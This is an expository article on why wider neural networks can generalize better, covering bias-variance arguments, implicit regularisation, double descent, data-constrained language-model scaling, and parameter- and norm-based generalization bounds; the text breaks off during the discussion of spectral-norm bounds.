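# Why wider neural networks can generalize better: overparameterisation, implicit regularisation and generalization bounds

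## The question and the terms needed to state it

A neural network is a function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure tunes until the network's outputs on a set of examples match the known answers. A network that sorts photographs into ten categories takes in pixel values and returns a score for each category, and its answer is the category with the highest score. The goal is for the network to give good answers on photographs outside the training examples, which is called generalization. Statisticians long advised caution about the number of weights, because a function with too many can fit random quirks of its examples as well as the pattern. Modern networks often have far more weights than examples, yet widening them further frequently improves their predictions on new data. It is not obvious why this happens, or whether any provable guarantee on a network's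 error improves too.

### Networks and their width

The simplest network that raises the question has one hidden layer. For an input x, a list of d numbers, and k categories, it computes

f(x) = V max(Ux, 0).

Here U is an h × d matrix and V is a k × h matrix. Each row uᵢ of U holds the weights for one weighted sum of the inputs, uᵢ·x. The maximum replaces negative sums with zero, an operation called ReLU ("rectified linear unit"). Multiplying the result by the matching column vᵢ of V gives its contribution to each of the k scores. A row and its matching column make up one hidden unit, so the function can also be written as a sum over units, f(x) = Σ vᵢ max(uᵢ·x, 0). The width of the network is h, the number of hidden units.

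Widening a network means raising h while keeping the data, d and k fixed. Each extra unit adds d + k weights, so the total is P = h(d + k), ignoring the constant offsets that practical networks add to each sum. For images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels and ten categories, each unit has 794 weights, so with n = 50,000 training images, P exceeds n at only 63 units. At that width and above, the network is overparameterised, meaning it has more parameters than training examples. A wider network can also compute every function a narrower one can, since setting the outgoing weights of the extra units to zero gives back the narrower network.

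A network with more weights than training examples can usually fit every example, but one with several outputs may need many more. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) constructs a one-hidden-layer ReLU network with a single output and 2n + d weights that can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions. A network with k outputs has to match k numbers per example, so *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) expects it to need nearer nk weights. For ImageNet, which has about a million images in a thousand categories, nk is about a billion, more weights than many networks for that data have had.

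Deeper networks stack several layers of this kind. The depth L is the number of weight matrices. The network above has L = 2, so many papers call it a two-layer network. The matrix between two hidden layers of width h has h² weights, so doubling h quadruples the number of weights in that matrix.

The same growth occurs in convolutional layers, which are standard in networks that process images. Such a layer moves small filters, often 3 × 3 pixels, across the image. Each filter takes all the channels of the previous layer as input and produces one new channel, and the layer's width is its number of filters. A layer with *a* input channels and *b* filters of 3 × 3 pixels has 9*ab* weights, so doubling all channel counts multiplies the network's parameters by roughly four. The factor is not exact because the image's colour channels and the number of categories stay fixed. *Wide Residual Networks*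 (Zagoruyko and Komodakis, 2016) lists 0.6, 2.2, 8.9 and 35.7 million weights for a 40-layer network at one, two, four and eight times its original width, so widening it eightfold increases the parameters about sixtyfold.

### Training error, test error and the gap

Training starts from random weights. Gradient descent then repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that most reduces the loss, a smooth penalty for wrong or unconfident scores. Stochastic gradient descent computes each step from a small random batch of examples. The distance from initialisation is how far the weights end up from their starting values.

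The training error is the fraction of the n training examples that the network gets wrong. The test error is the probability that the network is wrong on a new example from the same source, which experimenters estimate using held-out examples. The generalization gap is the test error minus the training error. Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" to mean this gap, while other writers use it to mean the test error.

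A network interpolates when it fits all its training examples exactly or to within a tiny tolerance. The tolerance is needed because cross-entropy, the most common loss for classification, keeps shrinking as the scores grow but never reaches zero, even after the network classifies every example correctly.

### The classical expectation

Suppose many people each collect their own n examples from the same source and train the same kind of network. Their networks will disagree somewhat. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, analysed learning through this disagreement. For squared error on a numerical target, averaged over training sets,

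expected test error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is the difference between the average of all those networks' predictions and the true function. Variance is the spread of the individual predictions around their average, and noise is the randomness in the answers, which no predictor can remove. A function with few weights is too simple to match the true function, but it hardly changes from one sample to the next. With many weights, a function follows its sample closely, including the sample's random quirks. On this view, test error follows a U-shaped curve as complexity grows, and the modeller tries to find the complexity at which it is lowest. Zero training error is then a warning sign, and Belkin and colleagues cite a standard textbook that treats it as one.

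A related version of the argument instead divides the error into approximation error, which is the error of the best function the network could represent, and estimation error, which is the extra error from having to choose a function using n examples. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014), in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, explained that under this argument, widening a network should lower its training error. Test error should also fall while the approximation improves, then rise as the network begins to overfit.

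The approximation error cannot rise with width, because the wider network contains the narrower one. That the other term rises with width is a hypothesis, which the decomposition does not prove. Neal (2019) points out in *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* that splitting an error into a sum does not force one term up when the other comes down. The trade-off does hold in some models, such as ordinary linear regression with fewer weights than examples, where the variance grows in proportion to the number of weights. Whether it holds for neural networks as h grows is an empirical question.

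### Explicit and implicit regularisation

Other things besides the number of weights can restrain a network. Explicit regularisation is a deliberate restraint on the solution, such as weight decay, which adds a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Zhang and colleagues also include dropout, which switches off random units during training, and data augmentation, which adds cropped or otherwise altered copies of the images.

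Implicit regularisation is a preference for some solutions over others that comes from the training procedure, without a penalty in the objective. Overparameterisation makes this possible because many weight settings then fit every training example. Some of these settings predict new data well and others badly, and which one training reaches depends on the starting weights, the step size and the update rule. In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues suggested that the preference might be for weights of small norm, and that extra units might allow solutions that are simpler in this sense than any available to a narrow network.

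The border between explicit and implicit regularisation is not sharp. Stopping training early is a deliberate act, yet both Zhang and colleagues and Belkin and colleagues count it as implicit. Inductive bias is a broader term that covers every assumption that steers learning, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) includes the choice of architecture and width among the sources of inductive bias. Researchers disagree about how much the training procedure contributes to generalization. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) reports a common belief that implicit regularisation is essential to the success of overparameterised networks, and adds that rigorous analysis is mostly confined to simple settings. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that larger networks can be more strongly biased towards simple functions, but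 that the stochastic optimiser is probably not a major reason why they generalize.

### Capacity and Rademacher complexity

Guarantees on test error start from a simple fact about averages. Take a network that someone fixed before seeing any data. Its training error is an average of n independent hits and misses, so it lands within roughly 1/√n of the test error. Training spoils this, because it chooses the network after looking at the examples and may choose one that merely happens to do well on them. The standard remedy is to prove that training and test error are close for every function in a set at once, which is uniform convergence (whether guarantees of this type can explain the effect of width is a dispute of its own). For a finite set of N functions, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every function in the set satisfies

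test error ≤ training error + √((ln N + ln(2/δ)) / 2n).

The ln N term is the penalty for choosing from a larger set. Networks with real-valued weights form an infinite set, so ln N has to be replaced by another quantity. This is generally called capacity, and it measures how many different labellings the set can fit. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) describes capacity in units of data, as roughly the largest number of examples that the set can still fit when the labels are random.

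Rademacher complexity makes this precise. Attach to each training input xᵢ a sign σᵢ, plus or minus one by the toss of a fair coin, and look for the function in the set F whose outputs line up best with the signs. The complexity is the average quality of that best match over all the coin tosses:

R(F) = (1/n) E[ sup over f in F of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) ],

where "sup" is the largest value the sum can reach or approach. A set with one function in it has complexity zero, since on average its agreements and disagreements with random signs cancel. A set of functions with outputs ±1 that can reproduce every pattern of signs has complexity 1, the most possible.

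Linear functions w·x lie in between. Suppose the weight vector w has length at most B and every input has length at most r. The best w points along the vector Σ σᵢxᵢ, and the match is B times the length of that vector, divided by n. Random signs make the terms of the sum partly cancel, so its average length is at most r√n, and R(F) ≤ Br/√n. This bound does not depend on the dimension d, so linear functions with a million weights can still have low complexity if B is small. Much of the theory of wide networks is an attempt to prove a similar result for f(x) = V max(Ux, 0).

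### Norms, margins and the general bound

The size of a matrix can be measured by different norms. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and the spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. The h × h identity matrix leaves every vector unchanged, so its spectral norm is 1 for any h, but its Frobenius norm is √h. Whether a formula grows with width can therefore depend on the choice of norm alone. With ReLU units, multiplying uᵢ by ten and dividing vᵢ by ten changes both matrices' norms but not the function. The path norm, which is the sum over units of ‖uᵢ‖ times ‖vᵢ‖, also stays the same under this rescaling.

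A norm means little without a scale for the outputs. Halving V halves all the scores but changes no classification. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore compare norms only in relation to the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A positive margin means a correct answer, and halving V halves the margin too.

The margin enters a bound through a modified count of mistakes, the ramp loss, which Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, use as their starting point. Fix a threshold γ > 0. An example costs 1 if its margin is zero or negative, nothing if its margin is at least γ, and 1 − margin/γ in between. The average cost over the training set is the training margin loss. It is never lower than the training error, since it also charges for answers that are right by too little. In the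 form that Neyshabur, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks*, use, the general bound is that with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

test error ≤ training margin loss + 2R(F_γ) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where F_γ is the set of ramp losses that the functions in F produce. The last term is of order 1/√n and does not involve the network. With 50,000 examples and δ = 1% it is about 0.02, or two percentage points of error. Any effect of width has to come through the other two terms, and γ sets them against each other. A larger γ makes the ramp less steep and so lowers the complexity, but more training examples then fall short of the threshold. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* (2021) presents the bound as exactly this trade-off. Once R(F_γ) reaches one half, the right-hand side is at least 100%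 and the bound is vacuous.

Applying such a bound to an actual network takes one more step, because F must be fixed before anyone knows how large the trained weights will be. Theorists therefore prove the bound for a series of sets, each with a looser limit on the norms than the last, and add a small term so that all the bounds hold simultaneously. They then use the bound for the smallest set that contains the trained network, which is why norms measured after training appear in the formula.

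### Three claims about width

"Wider networks generalize better" can mean that test error falls as the width h grows, that the generalization gap stays flat or falls, or that a proved bound falls. People often confuse these claims, but none of them implies another.

A network's test error can fall while its generalization gap grows. Suppose widening cuts training error from 20% to 5% and test error from 25% to 15%. The network improves even though its gap doubles from five points to ten. A useless network can also have a small gap. One that always gives the same answer has about the same error on training data and new data, so its gap is near zero. If the narrow and wide networks both interpolate, their training error is zero and the gap equals the test error, so lower test error means a smaller gap.

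A generalization bound limits test error only from above, so a bound that rises from 300% to 900% is compatible with a test error that drops from 10% to 8%. Neal therefore objects to the usual reading of classical bounds. He argues that an upper bound that grows with model size does not show that large models have high variance or high test error, and that showing this would require a lower bound for the cases met in practice. He also quotes a textbook defence of the usual reading, which holds that a loose bound is about equally loose for different models and therefore still ranks them correctly. The proof of the bound does not support this assumption about the models. Likewise, a bound that falls from 900% to 300% is compatible with any test error, including a rising one.

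The claim that a bound falls with width also rests on both a theorem and a measurement. The inequality is proved, but the evidence that its right-hand side shrinks with width usually comes from measuring the norms and margins of particular trained networks. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues therefore set two conditions for a complexity measure. A low value must be enough to ensure generalization, and the networks that training finds must have low values, which should decrease as hidden units are added. The number of weights meets the first condition, given enough data, but fails the second because it increases with width. A quantity that tracks test error across widths but has no theorem linking it to generalization meets only the second.

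## What happens to test error when only the width is changed

According to the classical argument, widening a network that already fits all its training examples should raise its test error. In 2014, Neyshabur and colleagues tested this on networks with one hidden layer by increasing only the width h.

### Widening past zero training error

The experiments used two standard collections of small images, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (colour photographs in ten categories), with every image shrunk to 100 pixels. The training sets held 50,000 images for MNIST and 40,000 for CIFAR-10. The widest networks had more weights than training examples. With 100 inputs and ten categories, each hidden unit has 110 weights, so this happens at 455 units on MNIST and 364 on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained by stochastic gradient descent to convergence, without weight decay or dropout. The cross-entropy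 loss was altered slightly so that answers with a large enough margin added nothing to it, which allowed the loss to reach zero.

On MNIST, 32 units were enough for zero training error. Test error kept falling as the network got wider than that, and it did not rise even when the weights outnumbered the training examples. Training error stayed at zero, so the generalization gap shrank too. The 32-unit network has only 3,520 weights, so on an easy task a network can classify every training example correctly long before it is overparameterised.

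The wider networks might have represented the digits better, and this gain in approximation could have hidden a growing estimation error. To rule this out, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a small network on all the images, with four units for MNIST and 16 for CIFAR-10, and then replaced every label with that network's prediction. Any network at least as wide can represent the new labels perfectly, so adding units cannot reduce the approximation error. They trained on 2,000 of these relabelled images and averaged over five runs. Test error still fell as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero.

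Neyshabur and colleagues then changed 5% of the labels at random to give the wider networks noise to fit. Test error still fell as width increased, with no significant overfitting. On the original labels, tuned weight decay lowered test error slightly but did not change the trend. Conjugate gradient, an optimiser that used the whole training set at each step, gave almost identical results to stochastic gradient descent. They concluded that training must keep wide networks away from bad solutions, since most weight settings with zero training error "would horribly overfit", a claim they did not measure.

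Neyshabur, Li and colleagues found the same decline in a larger width sweep in 2018. In convolutional networks, the gap often stays flat as filters are added. All these sweeps increase the number of weights along with the width, so they don't show which of the two helps. In *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020) separated the two by fixing a random subset of the weights at zero throughout training, which let them widen a network without adding trainable weights. They found that width was the main factor in performance and the number of weights was secondary, as long as the network still reached high training accuracy.

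### The same networks on random labels

Zhang and colleagues trained the same standard image networks once on the true labels and once on random labels, with the same training settings. Random labels have no connection to the images, so a network trained on them can do no better than guessing on new images, which means 90% error with ten categories. The results below are for networks without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation.

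| Network and data | Test error, true labels | Training error, random labels | Test error, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 14.3% | 0% | 90.2% |
| Small AlexNet (convolutional), CIFAR-10 | 23.9% | 0.2% | 90.1% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 47.6% | 0% | 89.5% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 0.7% | 89.4% |
| Inception V3 (convolutional), ImageNet | 40.2% | 4.8% | 99.9% |

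The small Inception network has a gap between training and test accuracy of 14 points on true labels and 90 points on random ones. Any quantity that ignores the labels has the same value in both cases, so it cannot explain the difference. This rules out three standard explanations of the small gap. The first is VC dimension, the largest number of points that a set of functions can label in every possible way. The second is the Rademacher complexity of all the functions the network can compute. Since the network can match random labels almost perfectly, this complexity is close to 1 and the bound it gives is vacuous. The third is uniform stability, a worst-case limit on how much replacing one training example can change the result.

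The experiment does not rule out complexity measures that depend on the trained weights, because training on random labels may produce larger norms or smaller margins than training on true labels. Zhang and colleagues allow for this when they say that their objection holds unless one restricts the set of networks further. The experiment also does not test the effect of width, since each comparison uses a single network size.

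They also tested whether explicit regularisation was responsible for the small gap between training and test error on true labels. Weight decay and random cropping together cut the small Inception network's test error from 14.3% to 11.0%. On ImageNet, data augmentation, dropout and weight decay cut it from 40.2% to 22.2%. These regularisers helped, but the networks predicted far better than chance without them. With dropout and weight decay, Inception V3 still fitted 91% of the random ImageNet labels. AlexNet, however, failed to converge on random labels under weight decay.

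In another experiment, only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels were random. The networks fitted every training set perfectly, and test error climbed steadily towards 90% as the fraction grew. Wrong labels therefore raise the test error of a network that memorises them, and the size of the increase depends on the network's width.

### Double descent

Belkin and colleagues, however, found that test error can rise with width over a limited range. They trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST images. As they added units, test error fell, rose to a peak, and then fell again, a pattern they named double descent. The peak came at the interpolation threshold, where a network is just large enough to fit its training set. This was at about 40,000 weights (the number of images times the 10 categories), or 50 hidden units. That is many more weights per example than Neyshabur and colleagues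 needed to fit their training set, probably because Belkin and colleagues used squared loss, which requires exact outputs rather than just the highest score for the right category.

In a simpler model that kept its first-layer weights at their random starting values, the predictor at the threshold was no better than guessing, while the widest predictors beat the best narrow one. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* traces such curves back to three decades before Belkin and colleagues' work. Belkin and colleagues suggest that few people had noticed them because classical statisticians mostly worked with a small fixed set of features or with regularisation that flattens the peak, and because the unreliable training of small networks can hide the peak.

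Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Double Descent*, looked for the pattern in modern networks. They mainly used ResNet18, an 18-layer convolutional network with shortcut connections between its layers. Its four blocks have h, 2h, 4h and 8h channels, and they varied only h, which is 64 in the standard version. They trained each network for 4,000 passes over the training data, with data augmentation but no weight decay. They added label noise at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20% on CIFAR-10, and at 0, 10 and 20% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. At 10% noise, a tenth of the training images have a randomly chosen wrong label.

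On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off around the threshold and then continued to fall. Adding label noise turned the plateau into a peak, which grew with the noise. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise. Noisy labels, data augmentation and larger training sets make the training data harder to fit, and each moved the peak towards wider networks.

Nakkiran and colleagues therefore measured complexity by the largest number of examples on which a training procedure reaches nearly zero training error. They proposed that larger networks may do worse when this number is close to n, and do better when it is well above or below n. The proposal is informal because it does not specify how close the number must be. It does explain why more data can hurt a network of fixed size, since adding examples can bring n close to the number the network can fit, where test error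 peaks. For some translation models, training on 4.5 times as many examples gave a higher test loss. Their intuition is that a network at the peak has effectively only one way to fit the data, so fitting even a few wrong labels makes it worse everywhere, whereas a wider network has many ways to fit the same data.

Stopping training when test error is lowest usually removes the peak. This agrees with their proposal, because the network then never reaches zero training error. They found one exception, ResNet18 on clean CIFAR-100, which had a peak even with the best stopping time.

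Weight decay removes the peak only if it is strong enough. OpenAI's summary, *Deep double descent*, describes the effect as occurring without early stopping or regularisation, but the paper it summarises also reports a peak for five-layer convolutional networks trained on noisy labels with a weight decay of 0.0005. In *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020) tuned the penalty separately for each model size. They proved that, with this tuning, a larger model never has a higher expected test error in linear regression on randomly projected inputs. The proof assumes inputs that vary equally in all directions. They have no theorem for convolutional networks, but in their experiments tuned weight decay also prevented test error from rising with size.

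*Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) found that test error was consistently lower in the overparameterised range, but concluded that a peak at the threshold is not a universal feature of deep learning.

### When the widest networks do worse

Test loss can also rise again far beyond the threshold. *Investigating the Impact of Model Width and Density on Generalization* (Xue, Whitecross and Mirzasoleiman, 2022) reports this "final ascent" in one-hidden-layer networks on MNIST and in larger image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With enough label noise, an intermediate width gave the lowest test loss.

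The amount of noise needed to produce a final ascent depends on the amount of data and the weight decay. With a fifth of CIFAR-10 and 20% noise, a weight decay of 0.0005 gave ordinary double descent, but 0.001 produced a final ascent. With all of CIFAR-10 and a weight decay of 0.0005, 30% noise was enough to produce the ascent if the wrong label depended on the true category, as human labelling mistakes tend to. On MNIST with 60% noise, the ascent appeared with a twentieth of the data but not with half of it.

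Xue and colleagues explain the ascent with a linear model whose first layer is random. They split its variance into a part that would exist with clean labels and a part due to label noise. When examples greatly outnumber input dimensions, the noise part grows with width, in proportion to the ratio of noise to sample size. Bias falls with width, but if that ratio is large enough, the increase in variance outweighs the decrease in bias. The 5% noise in the 2014 experiments was probably too little for this to happen.

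Weight decay can make the ascent more pronounced or remove the double-descent peak, depending on how it is set. Xue and colleagues used the same weight decay at every width, and a stronger setting made the ascent more pronounced because it helped intermediate widths most. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues removed the peak by choosing the best setting for each size.

### Language models trained repeatedly on the same text

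The same issue now matters in practice for language models, because computing power is growing faster than the supply of text. A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the cross-entropy of these predictions, and lowering this loss by 0.1 means giving the correct token about 10% more probability on average. Experimenters usually make these models deeper as well as wider, so the results below are about the number of parameters P and give only indirect evidence about width.

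In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) fixed the training text at 200 million tokens and trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters, or up to seven parameters per token. With the customary weight decay of 0.1, the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than the 600-million-parameter one, even after they tuned the step size and the number of passes over the text for each model.

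They then tuned weight decay as well. The best values were 0.8 for 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion. With these settings, test loss fell with every increase in size, closely following

loss = 3.43 + 0.05 / P^1.02,

with P in billions. The formula has three fitted constants and rests on four model sizes, so its limit of 3.43 for an infinitely large model is an extrapolation. Averaging the outputs of several separately trained models worked better still. Three models of 300 million parameters already had a loss below 3.43, and the estimated limit for many such models was 3.34.

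The usual weight decay was also too weak in other experiments. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) reports that a weight decay of 0.1 failed to prevent overfitting, and that results improved steadily up to 0.5, the highest value tried. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 257-million-parameter model on 100 million tokens and reduced its loss from 3.88 to 3.42 with much stronger weight decay. Their strongly regularised 1.4-billion-parameter model reached 3.35. Training on 100 million tokens instead of 400 million raised the loss more for larger models.

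Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, put a number on the cost of repetition. They trained hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion parameters for up to 16 passes. If n is the number of distinct tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the simplest version of their formula is

loss = E + A/P^α + B/(n(1 + R))^β + c·R·P/n.

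E is the unpredictability of language itself. The second term is the loss added by having too small a model, and the third is the loss added by having too little training text. The last term is an overfitting penalty that grows with repetition and model size. In more flexible versions of the formula, the penalty grows faster than linearly in each of R and P/n. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 cut the penalty by about 70%.

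Despite this penalty, when computing is limited it can be better to cut the number of training passes than the size of the model. With 500 million distinct tokens and a fixed computing budget, Lovelace and colleagues compared a 2.2-billion-parameter model trained for three passes with a 700-million-parameter model trained for ten. The larger model had a lower perplexity (the exponential of the loss), 17.7 against 20.4.

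The formula still implies that loss eventually rises with P at any fixed number of repeats, whereas Kim and colleagues saw it fall throughout. Tuning probably explains much of the difference, since Lovelace and colleagues did not adjust weight decay to model size. In *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) identified fixed settings as one reason earlier recipes led to higher loss at large computing budgets. They searched for the best settings at 110 combinations of data, model size and passes, and found that the best weight decay grows roughly as P^0.40 and as (number of passes)^0.66. A model ten times larger therefore needs about 2.5 times the weight decay. On 100 million tokens, the older recipe's lowest loss was 3.35, while better settings combined with averaging several models brought it below 3.20. They still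 found that larger individual models overfit faster, whereas averaging more models usually reduces overfitting.

### Language models trained in a single pass

Developers have usually trained large language models on each piece of text only once. Each batch is therefore new to the model, so the loss on it before the update is effectively a test loss. Training and test loss fall together, leaving almost no generalization gap for extra width to reduce.

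In the formula of Lovelace and colleagues, a single pass means R = 0 and the overfitting penalty disappears. What remains is the Chinchilla law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

loss = E + A/P^α + B/n^β.

A larger model lowers only the second term, so it improves by fitting the patterns of language better. Too little text still raises the loss through the third term, but it raises both training and test loss.

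These models are often not overparameterised either. Kim and colleagues give the Chinchilla recommendation as about 20 tokens per parameter, so P is about a twentieth of n. Belkin and colleagues made a similar point about ImageNet networks too small to interpolate, and thought the classical U-shaped curve was the better guide to them. The steady improvement of single-pass language models with size is therefore poor evidence about why networks that can memorise their data still generalize.

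### When wider is better, neutral or worse

The peak at the threshold rarely matters in practice. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) points out that common training practices such as early stopping should prevent it, and that studies of language-model scaling generally do not show it. A more practical concern is that large models can overfit small or noisy datasets, and how much they overfit depends largely on whether weight decay is retuned as the model grows.

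| Conditions | Effect of a wider or larger network on test error or loss |
|---|---|
| Single pass over fresh text | Better, because the fit improves; almost no gap |
| Past the threshold, with few wrong labels | Better |
| Near the threshold, clean CIFAR-10 | Roughly neutral |
| Near the threshold, with noisy labels or on CIFAR-100, trained to completion with little or no weight decay | Worse up to the peak, then better |
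| Far past the threshold, with many wrong labels for the amount of data and the same weight decay at every width | Worse |
| Repeated passes over fixed text, weight decay 0.1 | Better at first, then worse |
| Repeated passes over fixed text, weight decay tuned for each size | Better up to the largest size tested, with shrinking gains |

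## Why parameter counts and layer norms give bounds that grow with width

On clean data, test error usually keeps falling as a network gets wider, so a bound that accounts for this must also fall with width. The standard bounds rise instead. Some depend explicitly on the number of weights or the width. Others depend only on norms of the weight matrices, but those norms grow with width in ordinary networks.

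### Counting the weights

A network with P weights, each stored in 32 bits, can compute at most 2^(32P) different functions. In the bound for a finite set of functions, ln N is therefore at most about 22P, and the penalty for choosing among them is about √(11P/n). Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues state more generally that capacity is proportional to P whenever the weights have finite precision.

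Unlimited precision changes this little. The relevant capacity is then the VC dimension, and the gap between training and test error is at most of order √(VC dimension/n). Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that the largest VC dimension of a ReLU network with P weights and L layers lies between

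c · P L ln(P/L) and C · P L ln P,

where c and C are constants.

The upper limit comes from counting the labellings a network can give m fixed inputs as its weights vary. For each input, a first-layer unit is on or off depending on the sign of a sum that is linear in its weights. The boundaries between on and off divide the space of weight settings into regions, and a classical lemma limits the number of regions to roughly m^P. Within a region, each first-layer unit's on/off state is fixed for every input, so the sums in the next layer are polynomials in the weights. The same lemma then limits how many smaller regions these polynomials create. After L layers, the network can produce at most about m^(PL) labellings of the m points, but a VC dimension of m requires all 2^m. Since 2^m eventually outgrows any fixed power of m, the VC dimension cannot exceed the order of PL ln P.

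The lower limit comes from a constructed network in which each of the main first-layer weights stores a long string of labels as binary digits, and the later layers read out the digit for the given input. A sharper count of labellings therefore cannot remove the growth with P for ReLU networks in general. A better bound has to exclude extreme weight settings like these.

CIFAR-10, for example, has n = 50,000 training images in ten categories. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values, so d = 3,072. A network with one hidden layer of 128 units has P = 128 × 3,082 = 394,496 weights. Without the depth, the logarithm and the constants, √(P/n) is about 2.8, or an error of 280%. With 32,768 units, P is about 101 million and √(P/n) is about 45. It is below 1 only for networks with 16 units or fewer. For a network with a single output, restoring the omitted factors from Bartlett, Harvey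 and colleagues' upper limit raises 2.8 to about 15 and 45 to about 300.

### Limiting the size of the weights

In a 1998 paper, Peter Bartlett showed that generalization bounds for neural networks can depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, as they can for linear functions. Suppose the absolute values of the weights entering each unit sum to at most A. The unit's input is then a weighted average of the outputs below it, some with their signs flipped, multiplied by at most A. An average cannot match random signs better than the best of the outputs that go into it, so extra units do not increase the Rademacher complexity.

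Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015), in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*, extended this to a family of norms. They measured the weights entering each unit by an ℓp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of their absolute values. They then combined the units of a layer by an ℓq norm, where q = ∞ means taking the largest unit. If M is the product of these norms over all layers, then

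R(F) ≤ M · (2h^a)^(L−1) · R_linear, with a = max(0, 1 − 1/p − 1/q).

R_linear is the complexity of linear functions with weights of norm 1. For p = 2 and inputs of length at most r, it is of order r/√n. The width disappears from the bound when 1/p + 1/q is at least 1, as it is for Bartlett's norm (p = 1, q = ∞) and the Frobenius norm (p = q = 2).

The bound still depends on width if one limits only the ordinary length of each unit's incoming weights (p = 2, q = ∞), and with three or more layers no proof can remove this dependence. This is because one can make h copies of a unit near the top of the network and add a unit above them that averages their outputs with weights 1/h. The function stays the same, and no copy has longer incoming weights than the original. But the averaging unit's weights have length only 1/√h, so the product M falls by a factor of √h. A wide enough network can therefore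 fit any labels with M as small as one likes, so a small M alone does not guarantee good generalization.

The proof of the bound removes one layer at a time, a method called peeling, and the Frobenius norm shows most clearly why the width disappears. If a layer has Frobenius norm at most M₁, the squared lengths of its units' incoming weight vectors add up to at most M₁². The layer matches random signs best when a single unit, the one that lines up best with the signs, has the whole allowance and all other units are zero. A layer of a million units can therefore do no better than a layer of one. Removing the ReLU costs a factor of at most 2, which leaves M₁ times the same problem for the layers below. Repeating this down to the inputs gives a bound of order

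2^L · r · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F / √n,

where W₁ to W_L are the weight matrices and the subscript F marks the Frobenius norm.

The factor 2^L makes this bound useless for deep networks. Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir (2017), in *Size-Independent Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, avoided it by peeling the exponential of the signed sum and taking the logarithm at the end. The factors of 2 then accumulate inside the logarithm, and ln(2^L) is only L ln 2. After they chose the scale of the exponential to make the bound as small as possible, they obtained

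R(F) ≤ r · (√(2L ln 2) + 1) · ‖W₁‖_F ⋯ ‖W_L‖_F / √n.

For 20 layers, this replaces a factor of about a million with 6.3.

Golowich and colleagues also removed the remaining dependence on depth, under the further condition that the product of the Frobenius norms is at most M and the product of the spectral norms is at least Γ. In a deep network, at least one early layer must then be close to rank one, so it passes on little more than a single number. The network behaves almost like a shallow network followed by a function of one variable, which adds little complexity. Apart from logarithms of n, the bound is of order r · M · √(ln(M/Γ)) / n^(1/4). Neither h nor L appears in it, but it shrinks more slowly with n. They call the assumption "quite restrictive in practice", since M is 2^L if every layer has Frobenius norm 2.

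### Covering numbers and the spectral norm

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky obtained a bound that uses mainly spectral norms. They constructed a cover, a finite list of networks such that every network in the set gives nearly the same outputs on the training inputs as some network on the list. The logarithm of the list's length can then replace ln N.

To cover one layer, the proof limits the sum of the lengths of its rows. Any such layer can be approximated by averaging k very simple matrices, each with a single non-zero entry, and the error shrinks as 1/√k. For a first layer with d inputs and width h, there are 2dh simple matrices to choose from, so a list of all the possible averages has at most (2dh)^k entries. The logarithm of that number is at most k ln(2dh), where the width appears only inside the logarithm. Each later layer then stretches the approximation error by at most a factor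 of its spectral norm.

Let s_j be the spectral norm of layer j and b_j the sum of its row lengths. Apart from logarithmic factors, the theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most γ + O( rS/(γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ),

S = s₁ ⋯ s_L · [ (b₁/s₁)^(2/3) + … + (b_L/s_L)^(2/3) ]^(3/2).

In the full theorem, b_j can measure the layer's difference from any matrix chosen before seeing the data. Using the starting weights as that matrix leads to bounds based on distance from initialisation. The figures below use the zero matrix, so b_j measures the layer itself.

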